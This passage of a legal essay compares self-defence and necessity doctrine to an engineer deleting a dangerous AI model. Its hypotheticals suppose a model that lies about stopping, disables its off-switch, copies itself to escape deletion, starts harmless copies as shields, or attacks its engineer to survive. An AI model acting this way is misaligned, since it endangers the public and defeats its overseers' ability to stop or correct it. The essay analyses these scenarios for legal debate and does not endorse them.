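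Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. Coleridge had worried about who would choose the victim, but Brooke thought that nobody had to choose between the twins, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death". Coleridge had also feared that the defence would divorce law from morality. Brooke answered that allowing the operation would not clearly do so, because sincere people disagreed about whether it was moral. He then applied three conditions from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen. The act must be necessary to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must do no more than is reasonably necessary for that purpose, and the evil it inflicts must not be disproportionate to the evil it avoids. Brooke found that the operation met all three. He added that the defence requires neither an emergency nor an unjust attack, and that doctors in such cases would nearly always have time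 to ask a court first.

The engineer would have trouble with the first two conditions. Mary's body was already straining Jodie's heart, and the doctors agreed that both twins would die without surgery, whereas a draft command does not make disaster inevitable. Only cutting the artery could save Jodie, but the engineer might well save the town by disconnecting the model from the network instead of deleting it. Brooke's remark about asking a court would help a regulator more than the engineer, who has only an hour. If tests showed that a model would become dangerous within months, the regulator could ask a court first, as the hospital did.

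Lord Justice Ward reasoned that the doctors owed a duty to each twin and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. A company's safety officer might face a similar conflict if the law made her responsible for both the model and the public. But an ordinary engineer probably has no legal duty to rescue strangers.

Ward also compared the operation with self-defence. He wrote that "Mary is killing Jodie", although he refused to call her an unjust aggressor. He imagined a six-year-old boy shooting at everybody in a school playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, yet it would be lawful to kill him in defence of the others. Ward saw no essential difference between this and surgeons coming to Jodie's defence, which he called "quasi-self-defence".

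At the end of his judgment, Ward limited the ruling to very unusual facts. It must be impossible to save X without causing Y's death, and Y's continued existence must inevitably kill X within a short time. X must also be able to live independently, while Y cannot, whatever doctors try. A misaligned model would usually fail this last condition, since it could keep running for years if nobody stopped it. But the boy in the playground could also live for many years, and Ward had no doubt that killing him would be lawful. The engineer's lawyers would therefore do better to compare the model with the boy than with Mary. That comparison would still be difficult to make, because the boy has already opened fire and the model has only written a draft.

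*Re A* is a shaky precedent even for surgeons. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, a note from a hospital's department of clinical law, considers it very doubtful that they can still rely on the ruling. He thinks they might have to convince a jury that they had not committed murder or that they had a defence. Lord Justice Robert Walker, the third judge, thought the operation would be in the interests of both girls, partly because Mary's continued life brought her no benefit. Nobody could say this of deleting a model that works perfectly well.

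### The dispute over innocent threats

Ward declined to say whether the boy in the playground was morally innocent and left that question to the Archbishop of Westminster, who had sent the court written submissions. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether people may kill an innocent threat, someone who endangers others through no fault of their own.

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) describes a driver who hates you and chases you round a meadow in his truck. If you have an anti-tank gun and no other way to save yourself, you may blow up the truck and kill him. Thomson thinks you may also do this if the driver is a stranger whom a villain has just injected with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In her third case, a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff above the deck where you are sunbathing. If you do nothing, the man will crush you to death and survive. If you shift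 your awning, it will deflect him onto the road below and he will die. Thomson thinks you may shift the awning, even though the man is not attacking you or doing anything else.

Thomson explains all three cases by rights. You have a right that the driver not kill you, and he will violate it if he runs you over, even if he is not at fault. Because he is about to violate it and you can stop him only by killing him, he no longer has a right that you not kill him. The same holds for the falling man, because she believes that a person can violate a right without fault and even without acting. A bystander keeps his right because he plays at most a minimal causal part in the danger. You may not save yourself by turning a runaway trolley onto him, shooting him so that his body stops the trolley, or knocking him off a narrow bridge as you flee.

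The engineer is defending other people, but some philosophers think only the person in danger, or someone who loves that person, may kill an innocent threat. Thomson objects that a man would then lose the protection of others merely because nobody loved him. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code draws a similar line, but it only excuses the killing and does not justify it, and Thomson accepts that a parent may have an excuse that a stranger lacks.

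On Thomson's view, the engineer may delete the model if it will otherwise kill people and nothing milder would stop it, regardless of who trained it or whether it has intentions. The model may not fight back, because Thomson holds that if you may kill an attacker, he may not defend himself against you.

Michael Otsuka argued for the opposite conclusion in 1994. He restates the argument in three steps in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka, 2013). First, suppose a runaway trolley is about to run you over. You could destroy it with a grenade, but the explosion would also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. Otsuka thinks you may not throw the grenade. Next, suppose she is trapped inside the trolley. He thinks her location cannot make a moral difference, so you still may not throw it. Finally, suppose there is no trolley, but a tornado has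 hurled a person at you and his falling body will kill you. If you may not destroy a trolley with a person in it, Otsuka does not see how you could be allowed to destroy the falling person.

Otsuka extends this protection to some deliberate attackers. *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a Crooked Timber blog post discussing his work, gives the examples of a person under mind control and a person whose drink has been spiked with a powerful drug. Either may really intend to kill you without being responsible for that intention. Otsuka would forbid you to kill them, which the post calls counterintuitive.

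But Otsuka does permit killing some blameless people in self-defence. In one of his cases, you reach out to shake hands with a foreign dignitary while somebody projects a hologram of a pistol onto your hand. She reasonably believes that you are an assassin and draws a gun. Otsuka thinks you may kill her because she is responsible for the danger, even though she is not to blame for it. He considers her responsible because she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows their likely consequences.

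Jeff McMahan also makes the answer depend on responsibility, but he requires little of it. In his view, a pedestrian may kill a careful driver in self-defence if the driver's well-maintained car suddenly veers toward her. The driver is responsible enough because he chose to drive and knew that cars occasionally go out of control. McMahan agrees with Otsuka that you may not kill someone who bears no responsibility, but he doubts the first step of Otsuka's argument. Some people would throw the grenade even with the innocent person beside the track, since her death would be only a side effect. Smith (2023), in *Refuting Otsukas MET*, similarly objects that people who would kill the falling man can easily accept killing in both trolley cases.

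Otsuka now prefers a case of Thomson's in which you can escape a subway train only by forcing your way into an alcove and crushing the man already there. Most people think this is wrong, and Otsuka sees no moral difference between crushing this man and destroying the falling one. Jonathan Quong disagrees, because you would be taking over space to which the man in the alcove has a claim, whereas you make no use of a falling man's body or space when you destroy him. Otsuka replies that crushing a two-year-old would be at least as wrong, though a child that young may have no such claim. This is a good reply, but it shows only that Quong has not explained the difference, and many people will still feel that there is one.

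### Training as an excuse for the model

Otsuka and McMahan would ask whether the model was responsible for endangering the town. Training resembles the villain's injection in that somebody else produced the harmful goal, but the driver had his own character before the injection and will presumably recover it when the drug wears off. A model has no earlier character that its original training suppressed. In this respect training is more like an upbringing, and few people think a bad upbringing removes all of an adult's responsibility for murder. The injection is a closer comparison when an outsider tampers with a well-behaved model, for instance by secretly retraining it on malicious examples.

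The kind of right matters as well. Alexander and Simon's criteria for natural personhood include reasoning and autonomy, which are close to the abilities that make Otsuka's dignitary responsible. If a model with these abilities knew what its commands would do to the town and could have refrained from sending them, Otsuka's view would probably let the engineer delete it. Another model might be legally protected only because it can suffer, as animals are, and might not understand its own actions. Otsuka's reasoning would forbid deleting this simpler model, giving it stronger protection against a defender, although Thomson's reasoning would allow the deletion.

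The dispute matters less when more people are in danger. Otsuka's cases involve killing one person to save one person, and someone who accepts his conclusion can still think it right to delete an innocent model to save a town. The engineer would then have to plead necessity instead of self-defence and argue that the number of lives saved justified the deletion.

### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could phone the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour they realised that he was a confused man acting alone, and he landed once they had met his demands. The German parliament had this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind when it passed an Aviation Security Act, which took its final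 form in January 2005.

Section 14(3) of the Act allowed the air force to shoot down a plane as a last resort. Its pilots first had to observe the plane and try to warn and reroute it. If that failed, they could force it to land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. They could shoot it down only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and if there was no other way to avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the government, could give the order.

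Six complainants argued that this allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime deliberately. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The German constitution guarantees human dignity, so the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless. If the state shoots the plane down, it uses their deaths as a means of saving others and unilaterally decides whether they will live. The court held that this denies them the value every human being has.

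The judges also rejected the usual arguments for shooting the plane down. They called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to the state shooting it down. They held that it makes no difference that the passengers are doomed anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long she has left to live. This is hard to reconcile with *Re A*, where Brooke relied on the fact that Mary would soon die whatever the doctors did. The judges also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it owes the passengers the same protection and may use only constitutional means.

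Associations of pilots and cabin crew told the Federal Constitutional Court that the minister would usually have to act on suspicion, because interceptors cannot safely fly close enough to see much, messages from the cabin pass through the cockpit before they reach the ground, and the situation on board can change within seconds. The court found this convincing and thought it made the deliberate killing of innocent people even less acceptable. Its argument from dignity would apply even if the minister were well informed.

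The judges had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one that carried only attackers. In their view, the state respects attackers as responsible people when it holds them to the consequences of what they freely chose to do. Attackers can also end the danger at any time by turning away or landing, so they must bear the risk that the authorities misread their intentions. The court still declared all of section 14(3) void, because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons against such dangers.

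An aircraft flown by an AI model would count as unmanned today. An ordinary statute protecting AI systems would not change this, because the judges based their ruling on the constitutional dignity of human beings. If the constitution gave AI persons equal dignity, a court would have to decide whether a misaligned model was more like a passenger or a hijacker. The reasoning about hijackers, like Otsuka's, depends on responsibility, so it fits a model that understands and controls what it does. It fits the confused man over Frankfurt less well, and a model that others trained into harmful goals might resemble him. German criminal law allows self-defence even against children and the insane, but it expects the defender to get out of the way or put up with minor harm if she can.

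The point about uncertainty is also harder to apply to a model. The engineer could warn it and order it to stop, as a fighter pilot would warn a hijacker. But a model that promises to stop may be lying, whereas a plane that has landed is no longer a weapon. The warning might also prompt the model to send the commands at once.

The court expressly left open how criminal law would judge someone who shot down the airliner anyway or ordered it shot down. It did hold that the legislature may not make such an act lawful, which seems to rule out a statutory justification but not an excuse. Section 35 would rarely excuse the pilot, because he would seldom have a relative or close friend in the target area. Some German scholars would excuse him under an unwritten defence for extreme conflicts of conscience. An engineer who destroyed innocent AI persons along with a dangerous one might need the same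 defence. She would be in a better position than the minister, because a court that refuses to let necessity give officials a power to kill can still decide afterwards not to punish a particular person.

### Copies and instances as bystanders

The other instances of a dangerous model can be something like the passengers on a hijacked airliner. While one instance drafts commands to poison the town, thousands of others may be running on the same weights and helping students with their homework. The engineer might be able to stop the dangerous instance and leave the rest alone, but if she erases the weights and every backup, she ends all of them.

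Whether the homework instances are bystanders depends first on what the law protects, which Alexander and Simon thought hard to specify for a language model. The law might treat the weights and everything that runs on them as a single rights-holder, in which case there would be one attacker and no bystanders. A gunman who talks to his wife on the phone while he shoots is still one gunman, and the police need not spare him because the phone call is harmless. The German judges' objection to treating passengers as part of the weapon would not apply, because the homework instances really would be part of the attacker.

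If the law instead gave rights to each instance or each separately stored copy, the harmless ones could be bystanders. Otsuka, whom Smith quotes, defines a bystander as someone who neither endangers your life nor is responsible for whatever does. A copy would fit this definition if it had given the attacker no real help, such as computing power, passwords or advice, and was not about to attack anyone itself. Copies that run side by side can differ in whether they help an attacker. When AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the agents present took no part.

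The second condition is harder to judge, because all the copies got the same goals from training. A copy in the same situation may well do what the first one did. Genes predict murder very poorly by comparison, and the police leave a murderer's identical twin alone until he does something. Thomson's argument applies to someone who will certainly kill you, and she leaves open what you may do when this is only probable. If a second copy has the same access to the water plant and is working on the same instructions, the engineer has good reason to treat it as a threat too. If it can only answer questions in a chat window, it is a bystander for now, even though it might draft the same commands if it were at the plant.

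Separate copies could still count as one attacker if they worked together, most clearly if they shared a memory, followed a common plan and took over each other's tasks. A stored backup is a borderline case because, like the heavy man falling from the cliff, it does nothing. If the dangerous instance can restart itself from the backup, the danger lasts as long as the backup does, and the engineer may treat the two as one. If only the company can restart the instance, she does not need to destroy the backup.

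Suppose the harmless copies are bystanders and she cannot stop the attack without destroying them. Thomson would forbid this if it saved only one life, because it is like blowing up a trolley when someone is standing next to the track. Thomson allows a third party to turn a trolley away from five people onto one, but warns that not every act that saves a net four lives is permissible. The Model Penal Code's commentary on choice of evils gives more weight to numbers. It would justify a person who breaches a dike and drowns the inhabitants of a farm, if that is the only way to save a town. In *Re A*, Ward quoted a Canadian judge, Bertha Wilson, who thought that a court may not simply compare the number of lives saved and lost. The German judges did not accept that any number of lives saved could justify the killing.

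If each copy of an AI system had human dignity, as the passengers on a hijacked airliner do, a misaligned model could easily shield itself. It could start a thousand harmless copies on the same servers, and the engineer could not lawfully destroy them to stop it. A court could hardly allow the deletion because the model had created the copies for this purpose, since hostages do not lose their rights when a hijacker uses them as shields. A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by protecting only copies that had developed separately, for example over years of work with their own memories, because deleting one of these would destroy something that existed nowhere else.

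Protecting every instance would also have absurd results in ordinary use. Most instances last for a single conversation. If each had a right to continued existence, however little time it had left, a student who closed the chat window after finishing her homework would need a legal defence for ending one.

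## Killing before the attack comes: abused women and the imminence rule

If the engineer waits for the model to send its commands, she may be too late to stop the poisoning. Courts have faced this problem most often in the trials of women who killed violent partners during a pause in the violence. The engineer has not suffered as these women did, but a court trying her would also have to decide how early a defender may act.

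### The sleeping husband

In *State v. Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina considered the conviction of Judy Norman, who had shot her husband, J. T. Norman, while he slept. They had been married for almost twenty-five years, and he had begun to drink and beat her about five years into the marriage. He put out cigarettes on her, broke glass against her face, forced her into prostitution, often made her sleep on the floor and repeatedly threatened to kill her. She had left him several times, and each time he found her, brought her home and beat her.

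In June 1985 police jailed him overnight for drunk driving, and he came home angrier than ever. Norman told sheriff's deputies the next evening that he had been beating her all day. They said they could not arrest him without a warrant, and she said he would kill her if she had him arrested. Within an hour she took an overdose, and he told the paramedics to let her die. The following day she visited a mental health centre to discuss pressing charges or having him committed for treatment. When she raised this with him, he said he would cut her throat before anyone got to him. She also went to apply for welfare benefits, but he followed her, interrupted the interview and made her go home.

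That night, after he fell asleep, she carried a crying grandchild to her mother's house nearby and took a pistol from her mother's purse. She walked back and shot him in the back of the head. She felt that he was still breathing and shot him twice more.

The trial judge refused to tell the jurors they could acquit her on the ground of self-defence. They convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and she received six years in prison. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. It thought a jury could see the husband's sleep as "but a momentary hiatus in a continuous reign of terror" and find that she had taken her first opportunity to protect herself. Bennett (1989) writes in *Ending the Continuous Reign of Terror* that this decision relaxed the objective standard of reasonable belief.

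The Supreme Court reversed that decision and let the conviction stand. Self-defence required a reasonable belief that death or great bodily harm was imminent, and the majority took its definition of "imminent" from a law dictionary. The danger must be one that a person has to meet instantly and cannot guard against by calling for help or for the protection of the law. The judges thought that a sleeping man posed no such danger and that Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to stop the abuse in some other way. A psychologist had testified that Norman believed her death was inevitable, but the judges held that believing death is inevitable at some indefinite time is not the same as believing it is imminent. They also saw no evidence that her husband had ever come close to inflicting a life-threatening injury, so they considered her prediction speculative. They feared that if courts accepted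 such predictions, "homicidal self-help" would become a lawful answer to domestic abuse.

Justice Martin, who dissented, saw no need for any change in the law in Norman. He thought jurors should judge imminence from the defendant's point of view, as long as a person of ordinary firmness could have shared her belief. A woman who never feels safe, even while her husband sleeps, may reasonably believe the next attack is imminent. Martin added that the jury could treat the abuse as one continuing assault, lasting three days or even twenty years, with the husband still the aggressor while he slept. He was not much worried about invented evidence, because that risk exists in every self-defence case and because several witnesses had seen this husband's violence.

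In *State v. Grant* (1996), the same court declined to overrule the decision. Maryland's highest court has been more lenient. According to Maryland Appellate Blog's *Clear and Present Danger* (2017), it ruled that an abused wife who had hired a contract killer could argue imperfect self-defence, which reduces murder to manslaughter.

Under North Carolina's definition, the engineer would have trouble showing that the threat was imminent, even though she expects the commands within the hour. An hour is long enough to call the water company and ask it to run the pumps by hand. She would have a better case if she had only seconds, or if she had called and nobody had answered.

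### The hostage with three days to live

Angélique Lavallee lived for three or four years with Kevin Rust in the Canadian province of Manitoba. Morris and Pilon (1990), in *The Battered Wife Defence*, a briefing paper for Canada's parliament, report that he often beat her and that her injuries included a broken nose. On 30 August 1986 the couple gave a party. A friend saw Rust chase her outside, and several people heard shouting and thumping before she fired a rifle at him twice. The second shot hit him in the back of the head as he was leaving the room. On the way to the police station she said he had told her he would kill her when everyone left. But there was also evidence that a friend had twice seen her point a gun at Rust and threaten to kill him if he touched her again.

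Lavallee did not testify at her trial. A psychiatrist told the jury that she had felt trapped and believed Rust would kill her, and that the shooting was a final, desperate act. The jury acquitted her. The Manitoba Court of Appeal voted two to one to order a new trial, partly because the psychiatrist had relied on information not properly proved in court.

In *R. v. Lavallee* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal. Justice Bertha Wilson, whom Ward later quoted in the case of the conjoined twins, wrote for six of the seven judges, and the seventh agreed with the result. She held that jurors needed expert evidence to judge whether Lavallee's fear was reasonable, because a woman who has lived through many beatings may see the next one coming when an outsider would not. Shaffer (1990) notes that expert evidence could also explain why women stay with violent partners. Wilson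 held that jurors may not conclude that a woman lost her right to self-defence by staying.

The Canadian Criminal Code of the time did not mention imminence. It required a reasonable fear of death or grievous bodily harm and a reasonable belief that the defendant could not otherwise save herself. Earlier judges had added that the danger must be imminent. Wilson thought they obviously wanted to make sure that force was really necessary, since a long delay between an assault and the response suggests revenge. But a woman who has to wait until a stronger man attacks may be unable to defend herself by then, and Wilson said that requiring her to wait would sentence her to "murder by installment".

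Wilson compared Lavallee to a hostage whose captor says he will kill her in three days. If the hostage can survive only by killing him and gets a chance on the first day, it is reasonable for her to take it. This argument depends on when the defender has her last chance to act, which may be long before the attack. Wilson added that a battered woman may also kill for other reasons, so a jury still has to decide in each case whether the defendant acted in self-defence.

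The engineer might need an expert too, because someone who has tested a model for months may recognise warning signs in its logs that a juror would miss. But the psychiatrist mostly explained Lavallee's state of mind, and the jury could learn about Rust's violence from her injuries and from the neighbours. An expert on AI would have to predict what the model was going to do, and if it had never harmed anyone, no comparable record would support the prediction.

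### Imminence as one factor among several

Canada's parliament replaced the old rules in 2013. Under section 34 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), as amended, a defendant must believe on reasonable grounds that someone is using or threatening force against her or another person. She must act to defend against it, and her act must be reasonable in the circumstances. Imminence is now only one of several factors the court must consider, listed in the same line as "whether there were other means available". Others include the history between the parties and the proportionality of the response. The Department of Justice Canada's *Reforms to Self-Defence and Defence of Property*, a guide for lawyers, explains that no factor has more weight than another by default. York University's *Broadening the Scope of Self-defence* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court of Canada called this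 a "multifactorial reasonableness assessment" when it first interpreted the section, in *R v Khill*.

Two other changes would help the engineer. The section covers any defensive act, so she would not have to argue that erasing files is a use of force. Parliament also dropped the condition that the attack be unlawful. That condition had caused difficulties when the attacker was a child or suffered from delusions, and it might cause similar difficulties when the attacker is a model. But the guide interprets "threat of force" using the law of assault, which concerns what one person does to another, so her defence might still depend on whether the model was a person.

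Sheehy (2023), in *Self-defence*, describes her study of 91 women who faced murder charges between 1990 and 2005 in cases involving self-defence. Thirty-four went to trial, and 22 of them were fully acquitted. Sheehy cautions that too few cases from before 1990 were reported to show that *Lavallee* caused the acquittals. Another 49 women pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and she thinks the mandatory life sentence for murder puts heavy pressure on women to do so. An engineer could face similar pressure. If her lawyer could not predict how a jury would weigh imminence against the other factors on the list, she might plead guilty to a lesser offence despite having a good defence.

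### Three ways to word the rule

If the rule requires "imminent" harm, the harm must be about to happen. The Model Penal Code instead requires the defender's act to be "immediately necessary", meaning that she cannot wait any longer, though the attack may be some way off. The Code still sets a looser time limit, because she must expect the attack "on the present occasion". Its commentary gives the example of a person who uses force to stop an assailant from fetching reinforcements, because it will be too late to resist the larger attack once they arrive.

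A test of inevitable harm would have no time limit, but it would require near-certainty, much as Lord Justice Brooke did in the twins' case.

Lavallee's case fits the Code's wording well, because she said Rust had threatened to kill her that same night. Norman's case may fit too. She testified that she feared what her husband would do when he woke and took her to the truck stop that night, so a jury could find that the next attack belonged to the same occasion. Wilson's hostage would satisfy the Code only if her whole captivity counted as one occasion, but she would satisfy a test of inevitable harm if her captor was certain to keep his word.

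A model that is copying itself to other servers so that the copies can help it poison the town tonight is much like the assailant fetching reinforcements, and the Code would let the engineer act before any copy reached the pumps. If the company plans to connect a dangerous model to the waterworks next month, the poisoning is neither imminent nor part of the present occasion. The delay would not matter under a test of inevitable harm, but the engineer would rarely meet that test, because safety evaluations seldom show that a model is certain to attack.

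These differences matter less if the model is not a person and she has to plead choice of evils. Section 3.02 of the Code does not require the harm to be imminent, though many states have added that requirement. Israel's Supreme Court has accepted that, for a necessity defence, a danger can be imminent even if the harm is days away.

### What the rule is for

The majority in the Supreme Court of North Carolina and Wilson in Canada both explained the imminence requirement as a way to ensure that people kill only when they have no other way to save themselves. The American criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson argued in the 1980s that, if this is the purpose, judges should apply the lesser-means test directly. He imagined a kidnapper who says he will kill his prisoner in a week and brings him food every morning. The prisoner could kill the kidnapper on any of these visits and escape. Robinson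 thought the prisoner should not have to wait until the kidnapper was standing over him with a knife, since a defender may act as early as an effective defence requires.

The judges in Norman could reply that a strict rule prevents mistakes, even if it occasionally gives the wrong result. Frightened people may misjudge what someone will do next month, and nobody can check the prediction once that person is dead. An attack in progress leaves less room for error. The risk of mistakes is a good reason to demand strong evidence from a defendant who acted early, but it does not explain why her defence should fail when she has that evidence.

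Kimberly Kessler Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* (2004), which discusses both battered women and the invasion of Iraq, argues that imminence marks the point at which someone becomes an aggressor and is not just a stand-in for necessity. Criminal law requires an act as well as an intention before it punishes someone, and on her account imminence plays the same role in self-defence by requiring an act before someone counts as an attacker. On this view, if a man will certainly try to kill you next month but has done nothing about it yet, you may not kill him today, even if today is your last chance to stop him.

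Her view has an advantage when two parties fear each other. Suppose two neighbours each have good reason to believe that the other will shoot him next week, and neither can get help. If the only test is whether this is the last chance to prevent the attack, each is allowed to shoot first. The engineer and the model could end up in the same position if the model had a right to continued existence and learned that she was going to delete it unlawfully next week. It could then claim that attacking her today was its last chance to survive.

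The requirement that the defender expect unlawful force does not solve this problem, because both neighbours may reasonably expect it. Robinson's supporters would do better to accept that an aggressor must have done something but deny that he must have done it just before the harm. The kidnapper has already seized his prisoner, and Rust had beaten Lavallee and threatened her life. Judges could require both an act of aggression and a last chance to prevent its outcome, without asking how soon the harm would come. Justice Martin's idea of a continuing assault would fit this rule. Ferzan's argument gives good grounds for requiring aggression but weaker grounds for requiring imminent harm.

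### Idle models and models about to escape

Suppose a company is storing a model that it will connect to a waterworks next month. In tests on a simulated plant, the model repeatedly ordered poisonous doses. On Robinson's view, an engineer may not delete it today, because she has a month to persuade the company, warn the waterworks or go to a regulator. If they all refused to listen and she was about to lose access to the model, deleting it might become her last chance to prevent a poisoning. Robinson's view would then allow her to delete it, although it was not running.

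On Ferzan's view, the engineer may not delete a model that has done nothing, however few options she has left. The tests make this view harder to apply. If the model believed that the plant was real, it resembles a man who fires a gun at someone without knowing that it has been unloaded. The man is guilty of attempted murder under the Model Penal Code, and the model has arguably attacked someone as well. But its attack failed, and self-defence does not cover killing a person for an attack that is over. If the model suspected a test, it may not have attacked anyone. Ferzan's view would allow deletion only once the model began a real attack, which might be minutes before the poison reached the pipes.

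Suppose the model is running and its logs contain a plan to poison the town in three months. It is about to copy itself to so many servers that nobody could ever find every copy. Under Robinson's view, the engineer may delete it now if nothing milder would stop the copying, because she will not get another chance, even though the poisoning is three months away. She would still need good evidence that the model would carry out the plan. How probable the harm must be is a separate question.

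On Ferzan's view, whether the model is an aggressor depends on why it is copying itself. If it needs the copies for the poisoning, it has arguably begun its attack, although a court might call this mere preparation. If it has no such plan and is copying itself only to avoid deletion, it is more like someone who flees a country where he faces execution. The engineer would then be the aggressor if she deleted it, even though she would lose all control over the model by letting it go.

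### A danger that the operator can switch off

Norman had tried leaving her husband and had sought help from deputies, the mental health centre and the social services office, but she could not stop him from waking up in the same house. An operator can usually keep an idle model idle indefinitely by not starting it, and can usually stop a running one without erasing anything. She therefore has the least need to delete an idle model, which is the closest parallel to the sleeping husband. This difference counts heavily against using *Norman* or *Lavallee* to justify deletion, because the case for letting those women act early was that waiting would leave them defenceless.

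The comparison is closer when the operator is not in control, for instance because the model has disabled the off-switch or her managers insist on restarting it in the morning. An engineer with such managers would know, like Norman, that the pause would end. But she could probably take her evidence to a regulator or judge without risking her life, whereas Norman believed her husband would kill her if she had him arrested.

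## Necessity as a defence for officials: the Israeli interrogation ruling and the US targeted-killing paper

If the engineer takes her evidence to a regulator, he may want to delete the model himself or order the company to do it. Even if necessity could protect her, it would not authorise him to do either, because it is a defence and he needs a legal power. A person raises a defence after the act, before a court that looks at what happened on that occasion, whereas an official who has a power has it before acting and can plan around it and make other people cooperate. A passer-by who breaks a shop window to reach a fire extinguisher may have a defence, but the mayor cannot rely on that defence to send out crews to break windows whenever somebody reports smoke.

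### Interrogations in Israel

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on seven petitions against the General Security Service (GSS), the agency mainly responsible for fighting terrorism. Terrorist attacks had killed 121 people between January 1996 and May 1998. GSS interrogators sometimes shook a suspect's upper body so hard that his head swung back and forth, and one man had died after being shaken. They also tied suspects to a low, tilted chair for hours, with a sack over the head and loud music playing.

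The interrogators used these methods under official rules. In 1987 a government commission concluded that they could use "a moderate degree of physical pressure" when lives depended on a suspect's information, and that the necessity defence would protect them from conviction. The government accepted this, and a committee of ministers approved internal directives. The directives specified how senior an officer had to be to authorise each method, and required interrogators to consider how urgent the danger was and look for alternatives before shaking anyone.

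Israel's Penal Law exempts people from criminal liability for an act immediately necessary to save someone's life, liberty, body or property from serious harm, if there is no alternative. The state argued that an interrogator who shakes a man to find a ticking bomb therefore commits no crime. It saw no reason to prohibit an act that was not a crime, and concluded that his superiors could tell him in advance when the conditions for the defence were met.

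All nine judges held that the directives were illegal. President Aharon Barak wrote that necessity covers "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", whereas a directive sets general rules for future cases. He added that only a statute can permit officials to infringe a human right, and that sparing someone punishment does not give them permission to act. If the Knesset, Israel's parliament, wanted interrogators to use physical force, it would have to pass a law allowing it, within the limits of Israel's Basic Law on human dignity. An interrogator who followed that law would then have a separate defence, which covers acts that the law requires or authorises.

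The Israeli judges held that necessity gave interrogators no authority to break the rules, but that an interrogator who broke them could still plead necessity at his trial. A regulator who deleted a protected model without the power to do so could therefore still argue that he had no other way to save a town.

The state's argument is better than it may look. Many lawyers think necessity makes an act lawful and not merely forgivable, and it seems odd that a superior may not recommend a lawful act. But the act is lawful only because of the facts of the case, which somebody writing a directive does not have. He has to rely on substitutes, such as the rank of the approving officer, and interrogators will sometimes apply his rules to a suspect who knows nothing about any bomb. Some of the petitioners argued similarly that even if force was acceptable when a bomb really was ticking, the GSS also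 used it when none was. They therefore wanted a complete ban, even though it would cover the rare cases in which force might have been justified.

The judges left a gap by allowing the attorney general to issue guidelines on when interrogators who plead necessity will not stand trial. An interrogator who reads them knows in advance what he can probably do without being prosecuted. Complaints continued, and in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018) the same court considered another man's claim that interrogators had tortured him. An AI statute could have the same gap. If prosecutors announced that they would never charge anyone for deleting a model that had failed certain safety tests, they would in effect repeal part of the statute's protection without a vote in the legislature.

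Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal, but he thought the state had a natural right of self-defence and should not be left helpless in a ticking-bomb case. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year so that the Knesset could consider the matter. In the meantime, the GSS could use exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases with the attorney general's explicit approval. His colleagues did not adopt the proposal, though they admitted that they were disturbed by the possible effect of their decision on the fight against terrorism.

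The court was also prepared to accept, though it called the point contentious, that "immediate" describes the act and not the danger. An interrogator might therefore have the defence even if the bomb would not explode for a few days or weeks, provided that the explosion was certain and nothing else could prevent it. This is close to the test of inevitable harm, which has no time limit but which the engineer could rarely meet.

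### The killing of a US citizen abroad

In September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen reportedly killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and reputed al-Qa'ida leader. Crook (2013) recounts in *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis* that in February 2013 NBC News obtained an unsigned government paper on the legality of such killings. The government soon released what appeared to be the same text, marked as a draft of 8 November 2011.

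In this white paper, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), the US Department of Justice considered a citizen who was a senior operational leader of al-Qa'ida or an allied force and was outside the area of active fighting. It concluded that the government could lawfully kill him if three conditions held:

- An informed, high-level official had determined that he posed an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States.
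- Capturing him was infeasible, and the government kept checking whether it became feasible.
- The operation followed the laws of war, which forbid attacks that would kill an excessive number of civilians.

The government would also have to accept his surrender if it could feasibly do so.

The Department defined "imminent" so broadly that officials did not need clear evidence that a specific attack would happen soon. It argued that if they had to wait until preparations for an attack like those of 11 September 2001 were complete, they would not have time to respond. It also argued that al-Qa'ida's leaders were always planning attacks and might disappear before the next one, so the government might have only a short window to strike. Officials could also consider that a leader had recently been involved in activities that posed an imminent threat and that nothing suggested he had given them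 up.

Much of the Department's reasoning resembles Robinson's case of the prisoner who is allowed to kill his kidnapper a week early because he might not get another chance. But Robinson's prisoner knows what the kidnapper intends to do. The Department counted the government's ignorance as a reason to strike, since officials who do not know of every plot "cannot be confident that none is about to occur". The Israeli judges did not require the harm to be immediate, but they did require certainty that it would come, and the Department relaxed that requirement too.

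Under this definition, a regulator could call almost any misaligned model an imminent threat. A model that drafted commands to poison a town would count as recently involved in something dangerous, and nobody could easily show that it had dropped the idea, because it might lie. The condition that capture be infeasible would restrain the regulator more. A government may be unable to arrest a man in a country that refuses its consent, but a regulator usually knows where a company's servers are. The two cases are more alike if the model has copied itself to servers in a country that will not cooperate.

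The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the Department assumed the target was a senior al-Qa'ida leader and then concluded that no judge needed to be involved. It compared this to assuming that a defendant is guilty and then asking whether a trial would be useful. The Department said there was no suitable court, because judges would have to supervise the president's predictions about when force was needed. In *The devil in the (still undisclosed) detail*, Amnesty International demanded enough openness for outsiders to assess whether particular attacks were lawful, and reparations for the families of people killed unlawfully.

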